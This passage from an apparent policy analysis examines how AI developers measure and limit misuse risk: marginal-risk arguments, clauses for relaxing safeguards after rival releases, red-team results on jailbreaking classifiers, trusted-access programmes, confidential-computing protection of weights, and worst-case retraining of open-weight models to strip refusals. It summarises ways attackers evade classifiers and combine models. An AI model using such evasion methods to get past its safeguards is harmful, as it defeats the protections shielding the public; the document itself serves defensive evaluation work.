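Ziosi and colleagues compare marginal risk with GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new transport system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Unlike the rule in the example, GAMAB permits no increase in risk and suits situations where a new system replaces an old one. A railway can scrap its old trains when it buys safer ones, but when a developer publishes a safer model, the dangerous one it published last year is still on people's computers.

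Marginal risk can also look small because the total is already very high. In *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic argues that only three to ten companies build frontier models, so a single company's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another participant disputes this with an example of three developers with independent risks of 80% each. If these are chances of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one developer causes it is 99.2%. Without one of the three it would still be 96%, so each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, but it strengthens the critic's case against marginal limits, because a rule that allowed each developer to add up to five percentage points would approve all three.

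### Relaxing safeguards after a rival's release

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined 13 published company safety frameworks and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They comment that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

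OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed clause, added in April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models in that area, on several conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened.
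- It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

This clause may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance that described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework because its Astra model had come close to the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, says that Astra has reached that level and needs stronger safeguards, and still links to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. OpenAI was therefore adding safeguards at that point, even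 if the clause would have let it remove some.

The other companies' clauses are looser. Williams and colleagues quote the versions in force in October 2025. Anthropic, which has since revised its policy, said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind said it might adjust its security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. The EU Code's exemption from weight security follows similar reasoning. Microsoft counted a model's uplift over existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon counted it over public research and existing tools.

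Meta's February 2025 framework built the comparison into its "critical" threshold, which a model reached only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, two equally dangerous models could both fall below the threshold, because each could enable the catastrophe without the other. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the definition in practice. They compare the problem to the case of a miner who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could argue that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

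To use such a clause responsibly, a company has to show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues consider the first two very hard to show, since companies struggle to assess even their own models and often keep their safeguards secret. This is true for hosted rivals, but both are much easier to show for open-weight ones, because anyone can download and test the model, and its safeguards are almost certainly weaker than a host's.

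OpenAI's promise to remain more protective requires very little when the rival is open-weight, because almost any filter on a hosted model is more protective than one that users can delete. If open models trail by only four to seven months, a company could meet that condition within months of releasing a new model. The condition that matters is overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

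Williams and colleagues argue that lowering a host's safeguards after an open release leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers also know about the open model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. Switching from a closed model to an open one may be especially difficult. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open models takes considerable computing power and skill, but that an expert team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the result with everyone. The difficulty may therefore last only until a team does this.

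The argument for relaxing safeguards is weakest for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice or encourages suicide, the harm grows with the number of people using it, so a second careless company adds more victims even if the first is no better. The risk of losing control also adds up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. If a standard allows rival-release clauses at all, it should limit them to deliberate misuse.

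### What withholding a model still prevents

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that safeguards on one model do little good when an equally capable one is freely available. For example, Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models have become so useful for hacking that companies can no longer keep such capabilities from malicious users by restricting access, and that organisations should therefore focus on defending their systems.

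The reply is convincing when the public model is equally useful for causing the harm in question. Blocking a second open model with the same biological skills as the first would deprive researchers and businesses of its benefits, barely inconvenience an attacker, and protect the first developer from competition. The reply is less convincing when the public model is only close, because a delay of four to seven months gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same skills without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute regards this preparation time as one of the main reasons to measure the lag.

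A marginal limit also burdens developers unevenly. The first company to publish a dangerous capability must account for nearly all the added risk, while the companies that follow can use its model as their baseline. Open-weight developers that stay just behind the leader would benefit most. A host would benefit too, because each open release lowers the marginal risk of the host's own model. That could give the host a reason to weaken its filters.

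### Three ways to stop the drift

A standard could fix the baseline at a date, such as 2023, and compare every later model with the technology of that time. Developers could then no longer use each other's releases as an excuse. But the comparison would become less realistic each year. A trial's control group would have to work without tools that everyone else uses, and it would become hard to find participants who had not already learned from AI. A fixed date would also block a new model even if an equivalent one is already public. In the example with six baselines, the new model fails by 15 points against the pre-AI baseline, although it adds only three points to what attackers can already do.

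A cumulative budget would instead limit the sum of all increases. With a budget of 0.005 expected attacks a year, five models could each add 0.001, and the sixth would have to add nothing. A regulator would have to decide who gets a share, and if it approved the first applicants, companies would rush to release their models before the budget ran out. A host could give back its share by withdrawing its model or improving its filters, provided nobody had stolen the weights, while an open-weight developer would use up its share permanently. If a developer abroad published a model that added 0.004, the regulator could either leave its own developers with only 0.001 or ignore the foreign model and let the total exceed the budget.

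An absolute ceiling is the simplest standard to state but the hardest to measure, because it requires an estimate of total risk rather than of a difference between models. If the ceiling applies to the total risk from all models, then once other developers have pushed the total above it, it blocks every release that adds any risk. A separate ceiling for each model, measured against a pre-AI baseline, avoids that problem but also needs a budget for combined risk, because ten models could each stay just below the ceiling.

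A ceiling for each model, with a narrow exception, seems the most workable of these options. A developer could exceed the ceiling only if an equally dangerous model was already public and could not be recalled, and if its own model added nothing to the harm in question. Setting the permitted increase at zero, as GAMAB does, would prevent the drift that comes from allowing 0.001 each time, but not drift from measurement error. If a trial can't detect differences smaller than three percentage points, ten successive models could each appear to add nothing and together raise attackers' success rate by almost 30 points. The regulator would therefore have to compare each new model with both the first and the latest to qualify for the exception.

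## Evidence for hosted models and on-premises deployments

To show that a model stays below a risk limit, a developer that keeps the weights has to estimate two numbers from the earlier formula: *b*, the chance that an attacker gets dangerous help despite the safeguards, and *q*, the yearly chance that the weights leak. There is much less evidence about *q* than about *b*. Much of the most detailed evidence about *b* comes from Anthropic, which tests its own products and has an interest in good results.

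A host has eight main safeguards, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Safeguard | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Vetting users | Share of unsuitable applicants who get access |
| Trained refusals | Share of harmful requests refused, and of harmless ones refused by mistake |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Share of attacks stopped, hours of expert testing before one succeeds, and harmless requests blocked |
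| Misuse monitoring | Share of misuse detected, and the time this takes |
| Account bans | Time from detection to ban, and share of banned users who return |
| Patching | Time to fix a weakness, and share of repeat attacks the fix stops |
| Withdrawal | Time until the last user loses access |
| Protecting the weights | Time and money a specified attacker would need to copy them |

### Vetting and trained refusals

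Hosts know little about most of their users. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. If a programme checks applicants, the host could test those checks by submitting false applications and counting how many it approves.

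Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a test with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Testers turned off the extra filters that normally surround the model. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the requests through the API and 99.53% in Anthropic's own app, which gives the model standing safety instructions. The failure rate was therefore about 11 times higher through the API, although Anthropic hosts both versions. The model refused no harmless requests through the API and 0.34% of them in the app.

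These figures don't translate directly into *b*. Each test was a single request, while a determined attacker would keep trying. Anthropic also graded strictly, counting some answers as failures because they included procedural detail, even though they discouraged the harm. Many of the failures concerned illegal drugs. An average across 16 policy areas is a poor estimate of how often the model would help with a biological weapon, so a standard should require a separate figure for each harm it limits.

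### How well classifiers work

A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks a conversation and blocks dangerous parts of it. Fable 5.1 uses classifiers to defend against hacking requests in two stages. First, a probe, which is a detector that needs little computation, monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. It passes anything related to hacking to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Flagged requests usually go to an older, weaker model, so an attacker may still get that model's help.

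Testers mostly look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for most dangerous questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the first large test of the defence it is named after. Outside testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to find a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Anthropic's system. Testers looked for a single method to make the model answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A failure counted as serious if one method produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

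| Version | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

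The newest version has the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on a single failure. If its true failure rate were the same as the previous generation's, testers would have expected 3.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. If it were the same as the two-classifier version's, they would have found one or none almost half the time. The results are therefore modest evidence that the newest version is safer than the previous generation, and almost no evidence that it is safer than the two-classifier version. The evidence that it uses less computation is much stronger.

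Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest version and found its one serious failure after 30 hours. Nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the normal detail. These results are encouraging, but ten people working full time could match those hours in about a month, and a government weapons programme could put in far more. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that the paid testers found no universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A standard that requires hours of testing should therefore also specify the testers' skills and tools.

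Getting past a classifier doesn't necessarily give an attacker the model's full ability. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions. When testers disguised their requests in ways that could evade the older classifiers, its score fell to 49% with one method and 32.3% with another. The uplift *u* is therefore probably lower for attackers who have to disguise their requests. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the large difference between the two methods suggests attackers could find others that reduce the model's ability less.

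Outside companies also tested Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 questions, neither from the half that was clearly harmful. But in four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, testers produced a working attack by combining Fable 5.1's answers to innocent-looking requests with help from a weaker model. Anthropic considers this minor because the weaker model supplied the critical steps and could probably have done as well without Fable 5.1. That may be right, but testing one model at a time would not have revealed the problem. The result also gives some support to Williams and colleagues, who doubt that attackers gain nothing from using two models together.

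### Grading a jailbreak and counting false alarms

Developers and outsiders don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed one shortly after Fable 5's launch, but Anthropic denied it was real. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 and is developing it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale combines four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it.

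This scale is more informative than a count of jailbreaks, but it measures marginal risk, so a jailbreak's score can fall as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a user tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. An outcome-based standard that used the scale would therefore need a fixed baseline as well as the current one.

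A host can block almost all misuse of a model in a subject by refusing every request about it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, including many about ordinary health. In August it retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement doesn't compare how many attacks were stopped before and after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

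Developers also count false alarms in different ways. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, while the 0.05% in the table above is a share of requests to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A session can contain many requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A standard would have to require all developers to use the same unit.

### Detecting misuse across many requests

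Classifiers mostly judge one conversation at a time, but a skilled attacker can spread a project over many conversations and accounts. To detect this, a host has to keep records and compare them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for business customers that previously had zero-retention agreements. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling retention "essential" while admitting that it could lose customers over the requirement, especially if competitors don't follow.

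In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction separately, and that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. It previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it says will strengthen safeguards across interactions without ending zero data retention.

This is a good case for an outcome-based standard, because a rule that required 30-day logs would ban OpenAI's method even if it worked equally well. To compare the two, a regulator could have testers run mock misuse campaigns on both services and record how many each company detected and how soon. Some of the campaigns should last longer than 30 days, since Anthropic's logs would cover only part of a year-long project at any moment.

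Numbers of banned accounts are much weaker evidence. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 abusive networks. That number could rise because OpenAI got better at finding misuse or because misuse became more common. More useful evidence would include how long the networks operated before OpenAI found them and how many came back with new accounts.

### Fixing, withdrawing and protecting the model

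The suspension of Fable 5 shows how a host can withdraw and patch a model. Anthropic released it on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way around its safeguards, and the US government learned about their finding before imposing the export controls on 12 June. Anthropic suspended the model, trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

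The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. To show that the fix works more generally, Anthropic would have to test it against new variations created by people who hadn't seen the training data. The original problem may also have been small. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of exploiting one.

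Weight protection is the hardest layer to measure because a host hopes to have no thefts to study. The host could hire penetration testers, give them the time and budget of the attacker described in the EU Code, and report how far they got. A failed attempt wouldn't establish the exact value of *q*, but it would be better evidence than a list of security measures.

### When one jailbreak defeats every layer

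Layered safeguards provide less protection when the same trick can defeat several of them, for example by making a dangerous request look like ordinary research to the model, the classifier and the monitoring system. Suppose refusals miss 5% of attacks, classifiers miss 5% and monitoring misses 20%. If these failures were independent, only 0.05% of attacks would get past all three, but more would get through if the layers shared a weakness.

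Suppose that once a year someone posts a jailbreak that defeats all three layers, and that the host takes 18 days to fix it and leaves the model running in the meantime. The jailbreak works for about 5% of the year. If attackers learn of it immediately and are equally active all year, the average *b* rises from 0.05% to about 5%. With a one-day fix, it would be about 0.3%. In this example, repairing the safeguards faster reduces the risk far more than lowering a classifier's ordinary failure rate.

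A host can also withdraw the model until the fix is ready, as Anthropic did. This reduces the exposure but leaves every customer without the model. An outcome-based standard could let the host choose between a fast fix and a fast withdrawal, provided it counts how long attackers could use the jailbreak.

Combining different kinds of safeguards can also help. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers, and stopped more attacks when combined. A host should therefore report how often its safeguards fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

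### Looser safeguards for trusted users

Strong safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask dangerous questions, such as security researchers. Trusted-access programmes vet these users and loosen some safeguards for them. OpenAI launched one in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but vetted users of Mythos 5.1 face fewer restrictions in their field.

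The evidence for the public version of a model doesn't cover the version offered to trusted users. Trajectory Labs tested the classifiers around Fable 5.1, so its results provide little evidence about a user for whom Anthropic has relaxed those classifiers. The developer has to calculate the risk for each group of users and add the figures.

Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse the public version of a model, and five of them get dangerous help. A trusted programme with 2,000 members mistakenly admits one malicious person, and thieves take over two other members' accounts. If the programme's looser safeguards stop none of these three, the number of people who get dangerous help rises by 60%, from five to eight, even though the programme may serve only a tiny share of users. The risk could rise by more than 60%, because someone able to pass as an expert may also gain more from the model.

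Vetting and account security therefore replace classifiers as the main safeguards, and the developer should test them just as thoroughly. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials. The model's own judgement may not add much protection, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

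Developers can limit the damage by loosening only the safeguards a user needs. A biologist in Anthropic's life sciences programme doesn't automatically get help with hacking. OpenAI forbids members of its programme from passing their access to their own customers, whom it hasn't vetted. Being approved for the programme doesn't automatically include access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised hacking model.

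### Three forms of on-premises deployment

Once a customer runs the model, the evidence depends on how much control the developer has given up. On-premises deployments take three main forms.

| Form | Who controls the machine | Can the customer's administrators copy the weights? | How the developer can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware with encrypted weights | The customer owns it, but can't see inside the protected software | Only by defeating the hardware's protection | By withholding approval, if the site is online |
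| The customer's own cloud account | The customer manages it on a cloud company's servers | Probably, unless the developer adds encryption | By contract |
| Weights handed over under licence | The customer | Yes | By contract |

Google sells the sealed form. Its connected version of on-premises Gemini runs on a server that the customer buys in one exact, Google-certified configuration, and Google Cloud sends a technician to install the software. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, offers the looser forms. It packages its models in containers, which are software bundles that customers can run in their own data centre or a private cloud account. Customers can also fine-tune the model there, so a claim about the model's refusals has to cover its behaviour after fine-tuning.

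Some arrangements look like on-premises deployment, but the host keeps the weights. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep its activity logs in its own cloud account, but Claude runs on servers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners, so Anthropic can still patch or withdraw the model.

### How sealed hardware protects the weights

Encryption normally protects data in storage or on its way across a network. A model can't run while its weights are encrypted, so an administrator could copy them from the computer's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It typically works as follows:

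1. The chip maker builds a secret key into the processor, which the machine's owner can't read.
2. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a separate software environment whose memory it keeps encrypted. The owner's administrators can see that it is running but can't read its contents.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key that the chip maker can vouch for. This is called attestation.
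4. The developer's server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, and the weights become readable only inside the protected memory.

If an administrator changed the software to copy the weights, the fingerprint would change and the server would refuse to send the key. Google's connected version also needs constant contact with Google. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. This sets a measurable limit on how long an installation can run after it loses contact, which Cohere's contracts can't do by themselves.

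Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* presents the technique as protection for weights and prompts, but a developer could also use it to protect safeguards. If the approved software included a host's classifiers, the customer couldn't remove them without failing attestation. Laboratory evidence about the classifiers would then also apply at the customer's site, as long as the classifiers were up to date.

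Attestation proves which software is running but not what people do with it, so a criminal with a valid login would pass every check. Attestation also depends on the chips having no weakness that someone with physical access could exploit, and the customer has physical access for years. A developer should therefore have outside experts attack a complete server in their own laboratory and publish how long they spent and whether they extracted the weights.

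### When the logs stay with the customer

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the customer gets the audit logs and access controls for Google's on-premises Gemini. Without such logs, a developer may miss new jailbreaks and can't measure how often its safeguards fail in real use, so its estimate of *b* depends on tests run before installation.

Anthropic's scheme for hosted models is a possible compromise. Its automated systems examine a rolling window of the customer's traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials. They send warnings to the customer's own security staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. This probably works well against a rogue employee or an outside thief, but it works badly if the customer is malicious or if the person who receives the warnings is the culprit. A regulator could reduce this weakness by requiring the customer to report the number and outcome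 of the warnings it receives to an independent auditor, without revealing the conversations.

The scheme's success with customers doesn't show that it detects misuse. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these were large, self-selected buyers. Until the scheme was ready, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, and without the monitoring across conversations that it had called essential.

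Google Cloud also offers an air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks. Such a site can't maintain constant contact with Google, so the 30-minute shutdown can't protect it. The developer would need a substitute, such as a licence that expires unless a technician renews it. Patches also arrive late. If a site gets updates every six months, a jailbreak could keep working there for almost six months after the host has fixed it everywhere else.

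Being offline also has safety benefits. A remote attacker can't log in with a stolen password, and anyone who wants to copy the weights has to get into the building or recruit someone who works there. If a ministry has good physical security, its offline installation might be less risky than a connected one. The developer would need evidence of that security from a site inspection, because it can't observe the installation remotely.

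### Should the enterprise setting count?

In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) argues that developers should judge risk in the setting where customers use a model. Cohere rates the severity of malware as "high to very high" but its likelihood as low in businesses, because they typically control how staff use company systems. It rates the likelihood of discrimination as high when a model summarises job applications. Cohere accepts that the same model would have a different risk profile as a consumer chatbot.

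The basic argument is sound, because restricting a model to a bank's employees lowers *N*, the number of people who would try to misuse it. Testing a recruitment tool for discrimination is also more useful to its customers than testing it for nerve agent recipes. An outcome-based standard should give a developer credit for restricting who can use its model.

However, the credit should depend on evidence that the restrictions work. Cohere has no access to private deployments and leaves monitoring to the customer, so its low rating for malware depends on controls that it can't observe after the sale. Cohere could ask customers to show that they log use and investigate misuse, or have an auditor check a random sample of sites. The low rating also wouldn't automatically apply to Cohere's API, where many of its users start.

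The enterprise setting also doesn't reduce the harm after a leak, so the developer has to measure the model's uplift for attackers outside the bank.

Cohere doesn't focus on such rare catastrophes. Cohere (2025) names "evidenced risks" as a core principle, meaning those that are "known, measured, or observable". It criticises research on biological weapons for leaving out the stages of an attack beyond access to information and for not systematically comparing models with internet search. These were reasonable criticisms in early 2025, but a standard for biological attacks has to apply before any harm is observed. Cohere's models may well be too weak to help much with an attack. If so, capability tests showing this would be a better argument for its focus than the kind of customer it sells to.

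Cohere also uses a relative test for releasing a model, which it considers acceptable if evaluations show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. A new model that refuses the same share of harmful requests as its predecessor, but gives ten times as much uplift when it complies, could pass this test with ten times the risk. The comparison can catch a weakened safeguard, but it can't show that the earlier model was safe or that the same safeguard is enough for the new one.

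### One leak among many customers

In on-premises deployments, a single careless or compromised customer can leak the weights, however careful the others are. Suppose 50 customers each have a 0.1% chance a year of leaking them. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 5% in the first year and 39% over ten years. A developer that reported only a typical customer's 0.1% would greatly understate *q*.

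If every customer runs the same container, one flaw could also expose all of them at once. Cohere commissions independent tests of its containers before significant releases. These tests are the right kind of evidence, but they would be more useful if the company also reported how many hours the testers spent and whether they had administrator access, since a dishonest administrator at the customer's site would start with that access.

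A developer can reduce the damage from a leak by selling a weaker model for on-premises use than the one it hosts. Google's connected version, for example, supports only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. If better open-weight models are already public, a leak of the weaker model would add little risk, and the developer could meet the same limit with less protection at each site.

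## Evidence for open-weight models

For an open-weight model, the risk formula reduces to *R* = *N* · *u*, the number of would-be attackers times the uplift each gets from the weights. The evidence therefore has to cover the most dangerous version of the model that others could realistically make.

Tests of the released version of an open-weight model can completely miss dangers that appear after further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered detailed questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it beat the experts' score of about 20%.

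Refusals still stop people who can't retrain a model, but only until someone shares a retrained copy. Suppose 1,000 ordinary users and ten skilled ones would attempt an attack in a year, and the model raises anyone's chance of success by 0.0001 once it stops refusing. If only the skilled users can remove the refusals, *R* is 10 × 0.0001, or 0.001 expected attacks a year. If one of them posts the altered model online, all 1,010 users can use it and *R* rises to 0.101, about a hundred times as high.

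The evidence also has to be complete before release, because the developer can't monitor, patch or recall private copies if its estimate turns out too low. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's tools or training methods change. For weights that are already public, a bad result is useful only for warning defenders and informing the next release.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

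Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version it could. It wanted to test whether attackers could raise the model to "High", the capability level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. It also examined whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

The tests simulated an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost nothing, with little loss of general ability. It then made two specialised versions. It trained the biology version to search the web and solve expert-level problems, especially finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where early tests had shown the largest gap between the model and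 human experts. It trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text.

OpenAI compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged below High.

In biology, the worst-case version beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. It also did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests at least one other open model came close.

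In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The specialised version scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and neither model could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the specialised version would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. A criminal could make that many attempts on a local copy of a program, but doing so on a live network would probably set off alarms.

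OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version had reached High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also describes a review of the method by SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers received an early draft and unpublished training details, and had an hour to question the people who did the training. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

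As a result, OpenAI added training data on debugging protocols, wrote a new test based on protocols that are not available online, updated an old virology test and tried stronger supporting software for the hacking model. It declined to use such software in every test because it expected little gain. It also kept a protocol test that the reviewers considered unrealistic, and rejected a proposal to compare how often open and closed models refuse.

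### What a worst-case test can show

The tests are good evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done with gpt-oss in mid-2025. They also specify the attacker, much as the EU Code does for theft of the weights. A standard could likewise fix the attacker's budget, skills and data, so that a developer couldn't pass by simulating an amateur attacker.

OpenAI deliberately compared a specially trained version of gpt-oss with other open models that it had given no extra training. If the specially trained gpt-oss only matches one of these models, the most dangerous version that someone could train from that model is probably at least as dangerous. This strengthens OpenAI's claim that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. It is weaker evidence that gpt-oss was safe in absolute terms, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could gradually push open models up to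 High.

A worst-case test can't prove that a capability is out of reach, since a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong method. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their supporting software was simple, and they did not try restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

A later pair of models suggests how large the error could be. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI's model card for its August release, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to further training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On another test, it solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.AI says the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another group with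 enough money and skill might have made similar gains from them. OpenAI's finding that extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking is therefore a poor guide to newer models.

### Did later developers repeat the tests?

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. It also criticises OpenAI for comparing gpt-oss with a changing baseline under its internal framework. Z.AI's model card for GLM-5.3 includes hacking scores but no results for a maliciously retrained version. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found that the American company Thinking Machines published a much shorter model card for its first open-weight model than he expects from American developers.

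Government testers have done some of this work. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of the simulated 32-step network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of its target, whereas the leading models did so in about 20 of 41 tasks.

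Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so refusals did not hide its abilities. However, the assessment does not describe a version with extra training in hacking, so the results are a minimum for what attackers could get from the weights. Four days before the planned release, a developer could still have decided against it, but CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.AI had published the weights.

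### Filtering the training data

If the worst version of a model is too dangerous, the developer needs a safeguard that survives retraining. The most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

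The filter has two stages:

1. A simple program searches each document for terms associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which were about 92% of the main training data.
2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and removes those that appear to contain dangerous knowledge.

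The whole filtering process takes less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. To be cautious, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage for the main phase of training and removed every document the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the total. Using the second stage in the final phase reduced the share of documents removed there from 9.4% to 5%.

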